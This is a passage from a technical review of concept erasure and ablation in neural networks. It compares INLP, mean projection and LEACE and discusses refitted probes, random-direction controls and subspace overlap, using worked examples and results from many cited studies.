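Ravfogel and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, where their game has an exact solution. The best direction to remove is Xᵀy, the covariance between the activations and the label, whereas INLP first removes the direction of the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. These two directions agree only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in every direction. With centred data and two classes, Xᵀy points along the difference between the class means.

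*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) gives the geometric explanation. The support vector machine, the linear classifier that INLP used on GloVe, separates two classes by the widest gap. Only the points near the edge of the gap affect where the boundary falls, so the many points deeper inside each class can still be far apart after the projection. The difference of means, by contrast, uses every point.

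Haghighatkhah and colleagues' alternative to INLP, mean projection, removes only the direction of the difference between class means. For male-leaning and female-leaning words, one projection lowered classification accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to do so. With a third class of neutral words, two mean projections lowered accuracy to about 34%, compared with 12 rounds of INLP. However, a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of the points. The researchers also describe a version based on a multidimensional median, which resists outliers but takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions.

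They also looked at what INLP's extra rounds did. *Null It Out* had reported, surprisingly, that similarities between word vectors matched human judgements better after 35 rounds, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, when the classifier was already close to chance. One mean projection followed by 34 random projections raised the correlation to 0.478 on average, and INLP's 0.489 was within the range of those runs. The extra rounds seem to have acted like random deletions instead of removing subtle traces of gender, so they are poor evidence that gender has extra dimensions.

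### LEACE and the C − 1 bound

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, settled how many directions linear erasure requires. They proved that three statements about a set of labelled activations are equivalent:

- No linear predictor achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every label.

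Replacing the predictions for a class with their mean cannot increase the average of a convex loss, such as the logistic loss. For any linear predictor, replacing each activation with the mean of its class averages the predictions in this way, so the expected loss stays the same or falls. If all the class means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every input, so the original predictor was no better than a constant guess. If the means differ, a predictor can achieve a lower logistic loss than the best constant guess by adding a small weight on the difference between them.

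An edit of the form Px + b makes two class means equal only if P maps their difference to zero. Linear erasure therefore requires removing every difference between class means, and nothing more. The differences among C class means span at most C − 1 dimensions, so linear erasure never needs to remove more than C − 1 directions. For a two-valued concept, it needs to remove one, or none if the means are already equal.

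Many edits satisfy this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance:

1. Subtract the overall mean and whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the subspace that the class mean differences span after whitening, and project each activation onto it.
3. Undo the whitening on that projection, and subtract the result from the original activation.

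With two classes, these steps reduce to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the overall mean, δ the difference between the class means, and Σ the covariance matrix of all the activations. In the worked example, Σ⁻¹δ points along (1, 100). LEACE thus uses the classifier's direction to measure how much to subtract, but subtracts it along the mean difference. The table follows one activation, (1.5, 1), which is the mean of the first class plus 0.5 of noise in the first coordinate.

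| Edit | Measures along | Subtracts along | (1.5, 1) becomes | Refitted probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One INLP round | (1, 100) | (1, 100) | (1.490, −0.015) | 84% | 1.0 |
| Mean projection | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.250, −0.250) | 50% | 2.5 |
| LEACE | (1, 100) | (1, 1) | (0.495, −0.005) | 50% | 2.0 |

INLP leaves a large first coordinate that still contains some information about the class. LEACE erases the class and leaves almost exactly the noise. Mean projection also erases the class, but it moves half of the noise into the second coordinate. LEACE makes a smaller edit, but it is not an orthogonal projection, so it does not fit the ablation formula h − UUᵀh.

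The difference in rank grows with the number of classes. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE on three grammatical properties with 41, 45 and 12 classes. INLP used 779, 765 and 240 projections, while mean projection and LEACE used one per class. For two of the three properties, INLP hurt BERT's word predictions less than deleting the same number of random directions did.

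*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) illustrates the bound without using labels. It removed principal components from the embeddings of a document collection in three languages, where C − 1 is two. With one component removed, a linear probe could still identify the language with an AUC of 0.906. With two removed, the AUC fell to 0.634, and searches for relevant documents improved. On a collection of US Supreme Court documents, however, removing more components still fell well short of LEACE, since extra directions help little if they don't align with the concept.

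### What the number of directions can mean

LEACE removes fewer directions than INLP to erase gender, but its count is no better a measure of how a network represents gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for any two-valued concept, whether the network stores the concept in a single coordinate or spreads it over a thousand.

The number of rounds INLP needs depends on the coordinates as well as the network. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two independent normal variables, S and N. The label is the sign of S, so the concept has one dimension by construction. The activation is (S + aN, N), where a is a constant. If a = 0, INLP stops after one round. If a = 1, a regression probe finds the direction (1, −1), which recovers S exactly. After INLP removes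 that direction, the remaining one, (1, 1), gives S + 2N, whose sign still matches the label about 65% of the time, so INLP needs a second round. Removing only the first coordinate would have been enough, because it leaves N, which is independent of the label.

Changing the value of a loses no information, and the next layer of a network could undo the change. In simulations with a known one-dimensional concept, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs with a = 0, and took at least two rounds in all 20 runs for every other value tested. Jin and colleagues criticize studies that treat the number of rounds as a dimension, including recent work on video models that took tens of perpendicular probes as a sign of a distributed representation. They do not dispute that INLP erases the target concept.

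### What a linear guarantee leaves out

"No linear predictor" in the LEACE theorem applies only to convex losses. Suppose one class always has the value 0, while the other has the value 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 83% of examples correctly if the classes are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that AUC can also stay above 0.5 when the means are equal.

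A concept can also disappear from a dataset as a whole but remain within parts of it. If men and women differ in one direction among nurses and in the opposite direction among surgeons, their overall means can coincide while a probe trained only on nurses can still predict gender. Erasing gender within every profession takes up to one direction per profession. Haghighatkhah and colleagues did this by computing a mean difference for each of 28 professions, which raised the number of directions from one to as many as 28 for the same concept and method.

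The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the edit. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) found that LEACE leaves some of the concept readable on new data.

Nonlinear probes are a larger problem. In the worked example, removing the mean difference prevents every probe from recovering the concept only because both classes have the same noise. Real classes usually differ in more than their means. On GloVe, INLP, mean projection and R-LACE all brought linear classifiers to about chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, 81.6% after one mean projection, and above 90% after R-LACE.

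After a concept is erased linearly, a model's later nonlinear layers can make it linearly readable again. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports an experiment that applied LEACE to information about image backgrounds at layer 9 of DINOv2, a vision model, while the model could still be trained. At that layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. LEACE had made the class means equal, but the two classes still spread out in different directions. Linear probes could read the background again within two layers.

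To prevent nonlinear probes from recovering a concept, the representations of every class must have the same distribution, and there is no equivalent of the C − 1 rule for how many directions must be removed to achieve this. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that aims to do this and lets the user choose its rank. According to the paper, no rank is best in general, because removing more of the concept also removes more of the other information in the representations.

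Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method could hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. On the biographies, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reduced the gender accuracy of three further kinds of nonlinear probe to within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the majority guess, while profession accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%. A different probe might still detect gender, so this doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that erasure can work against several kinds of nonlinear probe without destroying the other information.

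## What an ablation shows at rank one and at higher rank

Erasing a concept from a layer hides it from probes, but it does not show whether the model needed the concept. If a model performs as well after an ablation as before, the usual argument is:

1. A probe can read the concept from the activations at some layer.
2. Removing the probe's direction removes the concept from that layer.
3. The model performs as well as before.
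4. Therefore, the model does not need the concept at that layer.

A parallel argument is that a large drop in performance shows the model needs the concept. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a version of this argument, that a substantial drop after an ablation indicates that the removed subspace is necessary.

Testing the second premise, that the ablation removed the concept, requires refitting the probe on the ablated activations. The original probe uses the direction that the ablation deletes, so it fails even if the concept is still present in other directions.

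The parallel argument also assumes that the ablation didn't damage anything else the model needs. Researchers usually test this by removing random directions. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction at all 80 layers of a language model to suppress a behaviour it calls derailing. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 on one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 on the other, while removing a random direction left them at 19 and 23. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on that direction, but the remaining derailments could come from relevant information that the ablation didn't remove.

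### Two copies of the same variable

Jiang gives a small example in which the second premise fails. Let y be 1 or −1, and suppose the network stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that reads only the first coordinate has the direction (1, 0), and removing this direction leaves (0, y).

| | Before the ablation | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | Reads y | Reads nothing |
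| Refitted probe | Reads y | Reads y from the second coordinate |
| Model that uses the first coordinate | Succeeds | Fails |
| Model that uses the second coordinate | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Both models need y, and the ablation did not remove it from either. A researcher who looked at performance alone would conclude that only the first model needs y.

The ablation failed because the probe's direction was the wrong one to remove. Removing the direction (1, 1) would erase both copies, so the example does not show that one direction is too few.

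With two exact copies, the usual regularised logistic regression would give them equal weight and find (1, 1). It can still go wrong when the copies have different sizes, because researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting a probe, then convert the weights back by dividing each by its coordinate's original standard deviation. Jiang warns about this preprocessing step. Suppose h = (y, 0.1y). After rescaling, the coordinates are identical and get equal weights, and converting back gives the direction (1, 10). Removing this direction from (1, 0.1) leaves about (0.98, −0.10). The ablation removes only 4% of the squared length, and a model that reads the first coordinate would be almost unaffected.

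Jiang found a probe direction with no more variance than a random one in Mamba-130M, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on one of the tasks described below. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. Jiang therefore disregards single-direction results when the direction has less than three times the variance of a random one.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues had already described the two-copy problem and found signs of it in BERT (*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, 2022). They estimated how much information BERT's activations contain about a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence. The first 384 coordinates had 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the other 384 had 2.6, and all 768 together had only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves. They then trained probes with randomly chosen coordinates masked, which pushed the probes to use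 every copy. Edits based on these probes changed the output of some fine-tuned versions of BERT for which tests with earlier probes had shown no sign that the model used syntax.

Larger models can also rely on different directions from a probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Of the 16 directions most aligned with the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 directions that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. All three sets were the same size, so the differences came from which directions they contained.

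### Amnesic probing

One response to the two-copy problem is to keep removing directions until no linear probe can read the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this into a test of what a model uses:

1. Run INLP until a linear classifier is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.
2. Remove all the directions it found from the model's activations, and measure performance on the main task.
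3. Remove the same number of random directions, to see how much damage comes from deleting so many dimensions.
4. Give the model the correct labels as extra input and retrain the layers that follow. If performance recovers, the missing labels are enough to account for the damage.

They applied the test to the activations that BERT uses to predict words. These activations have 768 dimensions, and before any removal BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

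| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role of the word | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

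A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did no harm. The second premise holds here, at least for linear probes. The conclusion still applies only to this layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier one.

The result for grammatical roles is much harder to interpret. The ablation removed 96% of the dimensions, and removing the same number of random dimensions did almost as much damage. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so the ablation had also removed other useful information.

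A rank-matched random control matches the number of directions but not how much of the activation they contain. On average, k random directions in a space of width d contain k/d of the activation's squared length. With ten directions and a width of 5,120, that is only 0.2%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own experiment, which removed a subspace while fine-tuning a model of that width. The subspace contained much more of the activation than a random one would, so the comparison could not show whether removing any other heavily used subspace would have had the same effect. The experiment also used only one random subspace, so it could not measure how much the effect varies between random subspaces.

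For single directions, Jiang controlled for variance by choosing random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's. Removing these random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.4%, so variance does not explain the cases where removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy much more.

### Refitting the probe

Jiang applied the refit check and the INLP test to networks trained on three tasks. At every position in a sequence, the network has to output a running state:

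- In Parity, it reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- In S₃, it reads a series of rearrangements of three objects and outputs their combined effect, which is one of six possible orders.
- In Dyck, it reads a sequence of brackets and outputs the nesting depth, meaning how many are currently open, from 0 to 10.

The study used 60 networks, each with four layers and a width of 128. There were four training runs for each combination of three tasks and five architectures: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU).

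After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a refitted probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. On Dyck, the refitted probe for the transformer's first layer was still perfectly accurate, even though the ablation had reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. On Parity and S₃, the ablation reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. So the information was still in the layer both when the drop was large and when it was near zero.

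Jiang then ran INLP at the first layer where a probe could decode the state well, removing up to 100 directions. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that each ablation removed, averaged over four networks. The brackets show the loss from removing the same number of random directions. The last column shows the accuracy of a probe refitted after the full removal, with chance in brackets.

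| Task and network | 32 directions removed | Full INLP removal | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 52% (0%) | 95% (0%) | 66% (50%) |
| Parity, Mamba | 37% (0%) | 46% (0%) | 51% (50%) |
| Parity, LSTM | 45% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 86% (50%) |
| S₃, transformer | 49% (0%) | 97% (4%) | 19% (17%) |
| S₃, GRU | 25% (0%) | 85% (3%) | 35% (17%) |
| Dyck, transformer | 83% (4%) | 93% (59%) | 31% (9%) |
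| Dyck, LSTM | 57% (28%) | 86% (63%) | 42% (9%) |

On Parity and S₃, removing the full subspace reduced performance by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Someone who removed only the probe's direction would have concluded that these networks barely relied on the state they had learned to track.

The contrast may be smaller than these figures suggest. In an appendix on control experiments, Jiang reports that removing one direction on Parity causes much larger drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. These don't match the main text's range of 0 to 4.9%. If the appendix figures are right, one direction mattered in both cases, though much less than the full subspace did in the transformer.

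The full removal was also incomplete in many networks. In seven of the ten combinations on Parity and S₃, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. In the Parity LSTMs, a refitted probe was still 86% accurate, yet the networks had lost 97% of their above-chance accuracy. These LSTMs resemble the model in the two-copy example that fails because it uses the deleted copy. They depended on the directions that Jiang removed, but the result doesn't show what would happen if all information about parity were removed.

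When erasure succeeds, the task makes a large drop almost inevitable. On Parity and S₃, the layer in question was usually the last of the four, followed only by a normalisation step and the output layer, which predicts the same label as the probe. If the output layer is linear, as output layers usually are, it is effectively another probe, so hiding the label from every linear probe should disable it too. The experiment therefore shows that deleting one probe's direction can leave the label available to another linear classifier, but it gives little evidence about variables that a network computes on the way to its answer.

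The effect was weakest for Mamba on Parity, with an average loss of 46% and a standard deviation of 40 points across the four networks. In one of them, removing 23 directions lowered a refitted probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the network performed as well as before. This was the only case in the small networks where erasure succeeded and accuracy did not fall. One possible explanation is that a nonlinear trace of parity remained and the normalisation step made it readable again. Jiang does not treat the result as a special property of Mamba because there were so few runs and they varied so much.

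On Dyck, removing 100 of the 128 dimensions reduced performance by 31% to 64% even when the directions were random. Jiang therefore recommends comparing the networks at 32 directions. At that rank, removing the probe's subspace reduced performance by 56% to 83% in the transformer and the two Mamba models, while removing random subspaces reduced it by less than 4%. The evidence is weaker for LSTM and GRU, where removing random subspaces reduced performance by 28% and 14%. Random removal may do more harm on Dyck because the network has to distinguish 11 depths, so weakening the signal can change which depth it represents. The ablations also took place at earlier layers, where there was more computation left to disrupt.

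Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models with a width of 768, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the same kinds of task. On Parity, removing up to 256 INLP directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 71% in Pythia and 89% in Mamba, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. But the probe's accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs across Parity and Dyck. On Dyck, removing INLP directions reduced Pythia's above-chance accuracy by 92%, but removing random directions also reduced it by 42%, again because the ablation removed a third of the layer.

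### Whether fewer directions would have been enough

By the C − 1 rule, linear erasure needs at most one direction for Parity, five for S₃ and ten for Dyck. INLP removed up to 100, so the extra directions could have contained other information the networks needed. On Parity and S₃, the number of directions removed can't by itself explain the damage, because removing as many random directions barely affected performance. But each direction INLP removed had helped a classifier predict the state, so together they could also contain related information.

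A direct answer would require removing only the differences between the class means, which Jiang did not do. The closest test removed all C − 1 directions that the probe's weights span, and a refitted probe still recovered its accuracy. This result is consistent with the C − 1 rule because the weights generally span a different subspace from the class means.

The theorem from *LEACE* implies fairly clearly that removing the one direction joining Parity's two class means at a layer would stop every linear probe of that layer from detecting parity. At the last layer, it should also bring a linear output layer close to chance, apart from any effect of the normalisation step. If so, ablating a single direction could be a valid test of whether the network depends on parity, provided that the direction came from the class means and a refitted probe confirmed the erasure.

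As with gender in BERT, one well-chosen direction can erase about as much as many INLP directions. In two cases in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), removing one direction with LEACE lowered a new probe's accuracy to 66% and 73%. Removing 20 with INLP lowered it to 67% and 75%, and random removal left it at about 89% and 93%. The comparison did not test whether removing one direction hurts the model as much as removing 20.

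Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did test this, by repeating amnesic probing on BERT with mean projection and LEACE. As before, BERT's original accuracy was 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Random directions, same number as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

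Mean projection and LEACE removed far fewer directions than INLP, and removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 93.7% and 94.1%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that BERT uses all three properties. The INLP results no longer supported that claim for the first two. But the effects were much smaller with mean projection and LEACE. Removing grammatical roles lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, compared with 85 under INLP. Fine-grained part of speech mattered most under these two methods, whereas grammatical roles had seemed to matter most under INLP.

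When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave BERT back the grammatical roles they had erased, accuracy rose to about 97% for mean projection and LEACE but only to 87% for INLP. This suggests that INLP had removed other information too. The results come from single runs on one model, but they are the most direct evidence that INLP's extra directions can change a conclusion about what a model uses.

Jiang describes the performance drops in the pretrained models as a lower bound on the drop from complete erasure. That is reasonable if complete erasure means continuing with INLP. A method that erased the label with fewer directions could reduce performance less, as it did in BERT. But a smaller edit at an early layer can leave nonlinear traces for later layers to use, in which case unchanged performance would be weak evidence that the model does not need the concept.

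### When random directions do more damage

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, also studied brackets but reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained small transformers, with two layers and a width of up to 64, to predict the next token in sequences with at least 20 types of bracket. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent bracket still open. Probes could partly read two other quantities: the nesting depth and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

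Removing the probe's directions for depth barely changed accuracy. For distance, Sharma and colleagues varied the rank and measured the change in accuracy on bracket pairs at least ten positions apart.

| Rank | Distance subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.0 points | −19.7 points |
| 4 | −0.6 | −30.1 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| 16 | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| 32 | −45.8 | −75.1 |
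| 64 | −93.1 | −95.9 |

At rank 64, both ablations delete the entire activation, so Sharma and colleagues treat the difference in the last row as noise. At every lower rank, ablating the distance subspace did less damage than ablating a random one. They take this as evidence that the model does not use distance, even in a form spread over many dimensions.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, that these subspaces overlap less than random ones with whatever the model needs at that point. It does not show that the ablation removed distance, because Sharma and colleagues report no refitted probe. The first premise is also weak here, since the distance probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances and a larger squared error than always guessing the average. Removing the distance subspace at ranks 16 and 32 did reduce accuracy, but with standard deviations of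 about 45 points. Random subspaces of the same size did even more damage, so we can infer little about distance in particular from those drops.

The location of the ablation may explain the small effects at low rank. The model finds the matching bracket through attention in its second layer. Blocking attention to that bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4. The probes, however, read the second layer's output, after the model has found the bracket. If the ablations were also made there, as the description suggests, they came too late to affect the search. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe's directions from the vectors that determine where the model attends. With 8 to 32 dimensions removed, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that these directions help direct attention, so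 the evidence that the model does not use them applies only to the later ablation.

The two bracket studies also trained their networks on different tasks. Jiang's networks had to output the nesting depth, so removing depth unsurprisingly ruined their answers. The networks of Sharma and colleagues had to predict the next token, and choosing the right type of closing bracket does not require the number of open brackets. A probe can therefore read depth from two networks that process brackets even when only one of them needs it.

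Another of Jiang's experiments shows how much the training target matters. One group of transformers learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and another learned to predict the depth from the same kind of input. At the third layer, a probe for bracket type was 96% accurate in the first group and 54% accurate in the second, compared with 50% by chance.

Depth and distance also appear to matter in larger models when the answer depends on them. *H-Probes* asked language models to write the shortest path between two points in a tree. In a 14-billion-parameter model, removing a six-dimensional subspace for depth and distance lowered accuracy about as much as removing the top six principal components of the activations. On maths word problems that the models had originally solved, removing the distance subspace lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in one model and 33.8 in another, compared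 with 2.7 and 6.2 points for random subspaces of the same rank.

### Language in multilingual models

Earlier work suggested that language models reason better in some languages when the part of their activations that represents the language is suppressed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits remove the language and whether they improve reasoning. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and the same maths problems in 11 languages. One method built a subspace of up to ten dimensions from the mean activations for each language. A second used differences between translations of the same problem and allowed up to 100 dimensions.

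Removing a ten-dimensional subspace built from the means lowered the original language probe's accuracy from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, but left it at 95% in the fourth. A refitted probe remained at least 99.7% accurate in every test, including those that removed 100 dimensions. Only the refitted probe showed that the erasure had failed. The random control did not show this, because removing random subspaces did not affect even the original probe.

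This result is consistent with the C − 1 rule, under which ten directions should be enough to erase 11 languages. The ten-dimensional subspace contains all the differences between the language means on MATH, the dataset from which Punglia and colleagues estimated it, so removing it would have made linear probes fail on that data. But they trained and tested the probes on another set of problems, MGSM, where the language means must differ in further directions. On MGSM, the ten dimensions contained only 24% to 45% of the squared length of the differences between translations at the layers where this share was lowest.

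Punglia and colleagues then edited the activations of Qwen2.5-7B before it wrote its answers. They weakened the language component in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper ones. An answer counted towards joint accuracy only if it was correct and in the language of the question.

| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Rank 1, standard strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |
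| Rank 10, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |

Of the 37 edits that Punglia and colleagues tried, the rank-ten edit did best on correctness alone. However, it lowered the model's joint accuracy by 8.8 points, while the rank-one edit raised it by 1.6 points. The rank-ten edit also used half the strength of the rank-one edit, so rank is not the only difference between them. Punglia and colleagues chose the rank-one edit on the same problems they used to evaluate it, so its small advantage needs confirmation on new data.

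Neither edit shows that the model reasons better without language information. At the standard strength, an edit removes only 30% of the chosen component in the middle layers, and a refitted probe could compensate by increasing its weights. The rank-ten edit may have raised accuracy partly by moving the model into a language in which it is better at maths. Punglia and colleagues produced a similar pattern without editing activations when they gave Qwen2.5-7B worked examples and an answer cue in English but left the question in its original language. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, and the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 points.

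## When two concepts count as entangled

In the multilingual experiments, an edit aimed at language also changed how many maths problems the model solved. Side effects like this may mean that two concepts are entangled. To test this, some researchers measure how closely the directions of the two concept subspaces align, while others train probes to find what information each subspace contains and what remains outside it. Both results depend on the rank of the subspaces, and raising it can make the same two concepts look more or less entangled.

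### Principal angles and overlap

Two lines have a single angle between them, but two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles. One can find them a pair at a time:

1. Choose one unit vector in each subspace so that the angle between the two vectors is as small as possible. This is the first principal angle.
2. Repeat the search, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen.
3. Stop when the smaller subspace has no directions left.

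A single calculation gives all the principal angles between the two subspaces. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the subspaces, UᵀV contains the dot products between the basis vectors, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) describes this relationship.

The most common summary is the mean squared cosine, usually called the overlap:

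overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The overlap between two subspaces equals the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, divided by k. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones.

Suppose one plane contains (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and another contains (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The only nonzero dot product between the two pairs is 0.8. The principal angles are therefore 37 and 90 degrees, and the overlap is 0.64/2 = 0.32.

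Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* that overlap is the average share of squared length that ablating one subspace removes from vectors in the other. In the example, ablating the second plane removes 64% of the squared length of (1, 0, 0, 0) and none from (0, 1, 0, 0), an average of 32%.

The average treats every direction in the subspace as equally important, but activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. If 99% of the variance in the first plane lay along (0, 1, 0, 0), removing the second plane would remove less than 1% of the variance. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025), a study of speech models, therefore measures how much of one subspace's variance remains after removing the directions of the other. This measure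 still requires choosing a rank, and the study used 35 for both speech sounds and speakers.

Papers also summarise the angles in other ways, and the choice of summary can change a result. Feucht and colleagues average the cosines without squaring them, which would give 0.4 in the example. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) tested whether language models are less accurate on topics whose subspaces are more closely aligned, using 20 groups of topics in each of eight languages. In Russian, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was −0.56 when alignment was measured by the average similarity, but 0.19 when it was measured by the largest similarity.

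### How rank changes the overlap

Researchers usually list a concept's directions in order of importance and keep the first k. Suppose two concepts have ten directions each, and every direction of one is perpendicular to every direction of the other, except for the shared directions listed in the table.

| Shared directions | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first of each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
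| The second of each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The first two, in opposite order | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At k = 1, the concepts in the first row look identical and those in the other two rows look completely separate. At k = 10, all three pairs look mostly separate. In the third row, adding one direction raises the overlap from 0 to 1. This could happen in practice if two directions explain similar amounts of variance, because a small change in the data can then reverse their order.

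The overlap falls along the first row only because it is an average of k squared cosines, whose sum stays at 1. Removing ten directions of one concept still deletes the other concept's most important direction, just as removing one did, so the overlap can fall without the damage decreasing.

When two subspaces differ in size, their measured overlap also depends on which dimension a researcher divides by. Suppose the single direction for gender lies inside a 27-dimensional subspace for profession. Dividing the sum of squared cosines by the smaller dimension gives an overlap of 1, because the whole gender subspace is inside the profession subspace. Dividing by the larger gives 1/27, or about 0.04, because gender covers only one of the profession subspace's 27 dimensions. Sizes can differ even when a researcher applies the same rule to both concepts. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality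 For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) compares a language subspace with a subspace for meaning, keeping as many directions of each as it takes to capture 20% of the energy (the total squared length). It then adjusts the result for the overlap expected by chance.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

The chance level for the mean squared cosine is k/d, the same as for random ablations. We can derive this by choosing perpendicular axes so that the first k span the random subspace. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and because the subspace is random, each square is 1/d on average. The first k squares therefore add up to k/d on average, which is also the expected overlap of two random k-dimensional subspaces.

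The best-aligned pair of directions is much closer than this average suggests. Aubrun derives how the principal angles are distributed when the width is very large and the ratio a = k/d is fixed. For two subspaces of equal dimension, at most half the width, the squared cosines range from 0 to 4a(1 − a). *On Eigenvalues of the sum of two random projections* (2012) cites a result by Johnstone that the largest value concentrates near this upper limit. The table applies both formulas to a width of 768. The last two columns are approximate, especially at low ranks.

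| Rank | Mean overlap | Largest cosine | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.23 | 77° |
| 40 | 0.052 | 0.44 | 64° |
| 100 | 0.130 | 0.67 | 48° |
| 200 | 0.260 | 0.88 | 29° |
| 384 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0° |

When a is small, the largest squared cosine is nearly four times the mean. Chance alone would produce a cosine of 0.44 as the best match between two 40-dimensional subspaces, though the same cosine would be striking if a researcher had chosen one direction for each concept in advance. Two subspaces with more than 384 dimensions each must share some directions exactly. For example, any two 400-dimensional subspaces share at least 32 dimensions.

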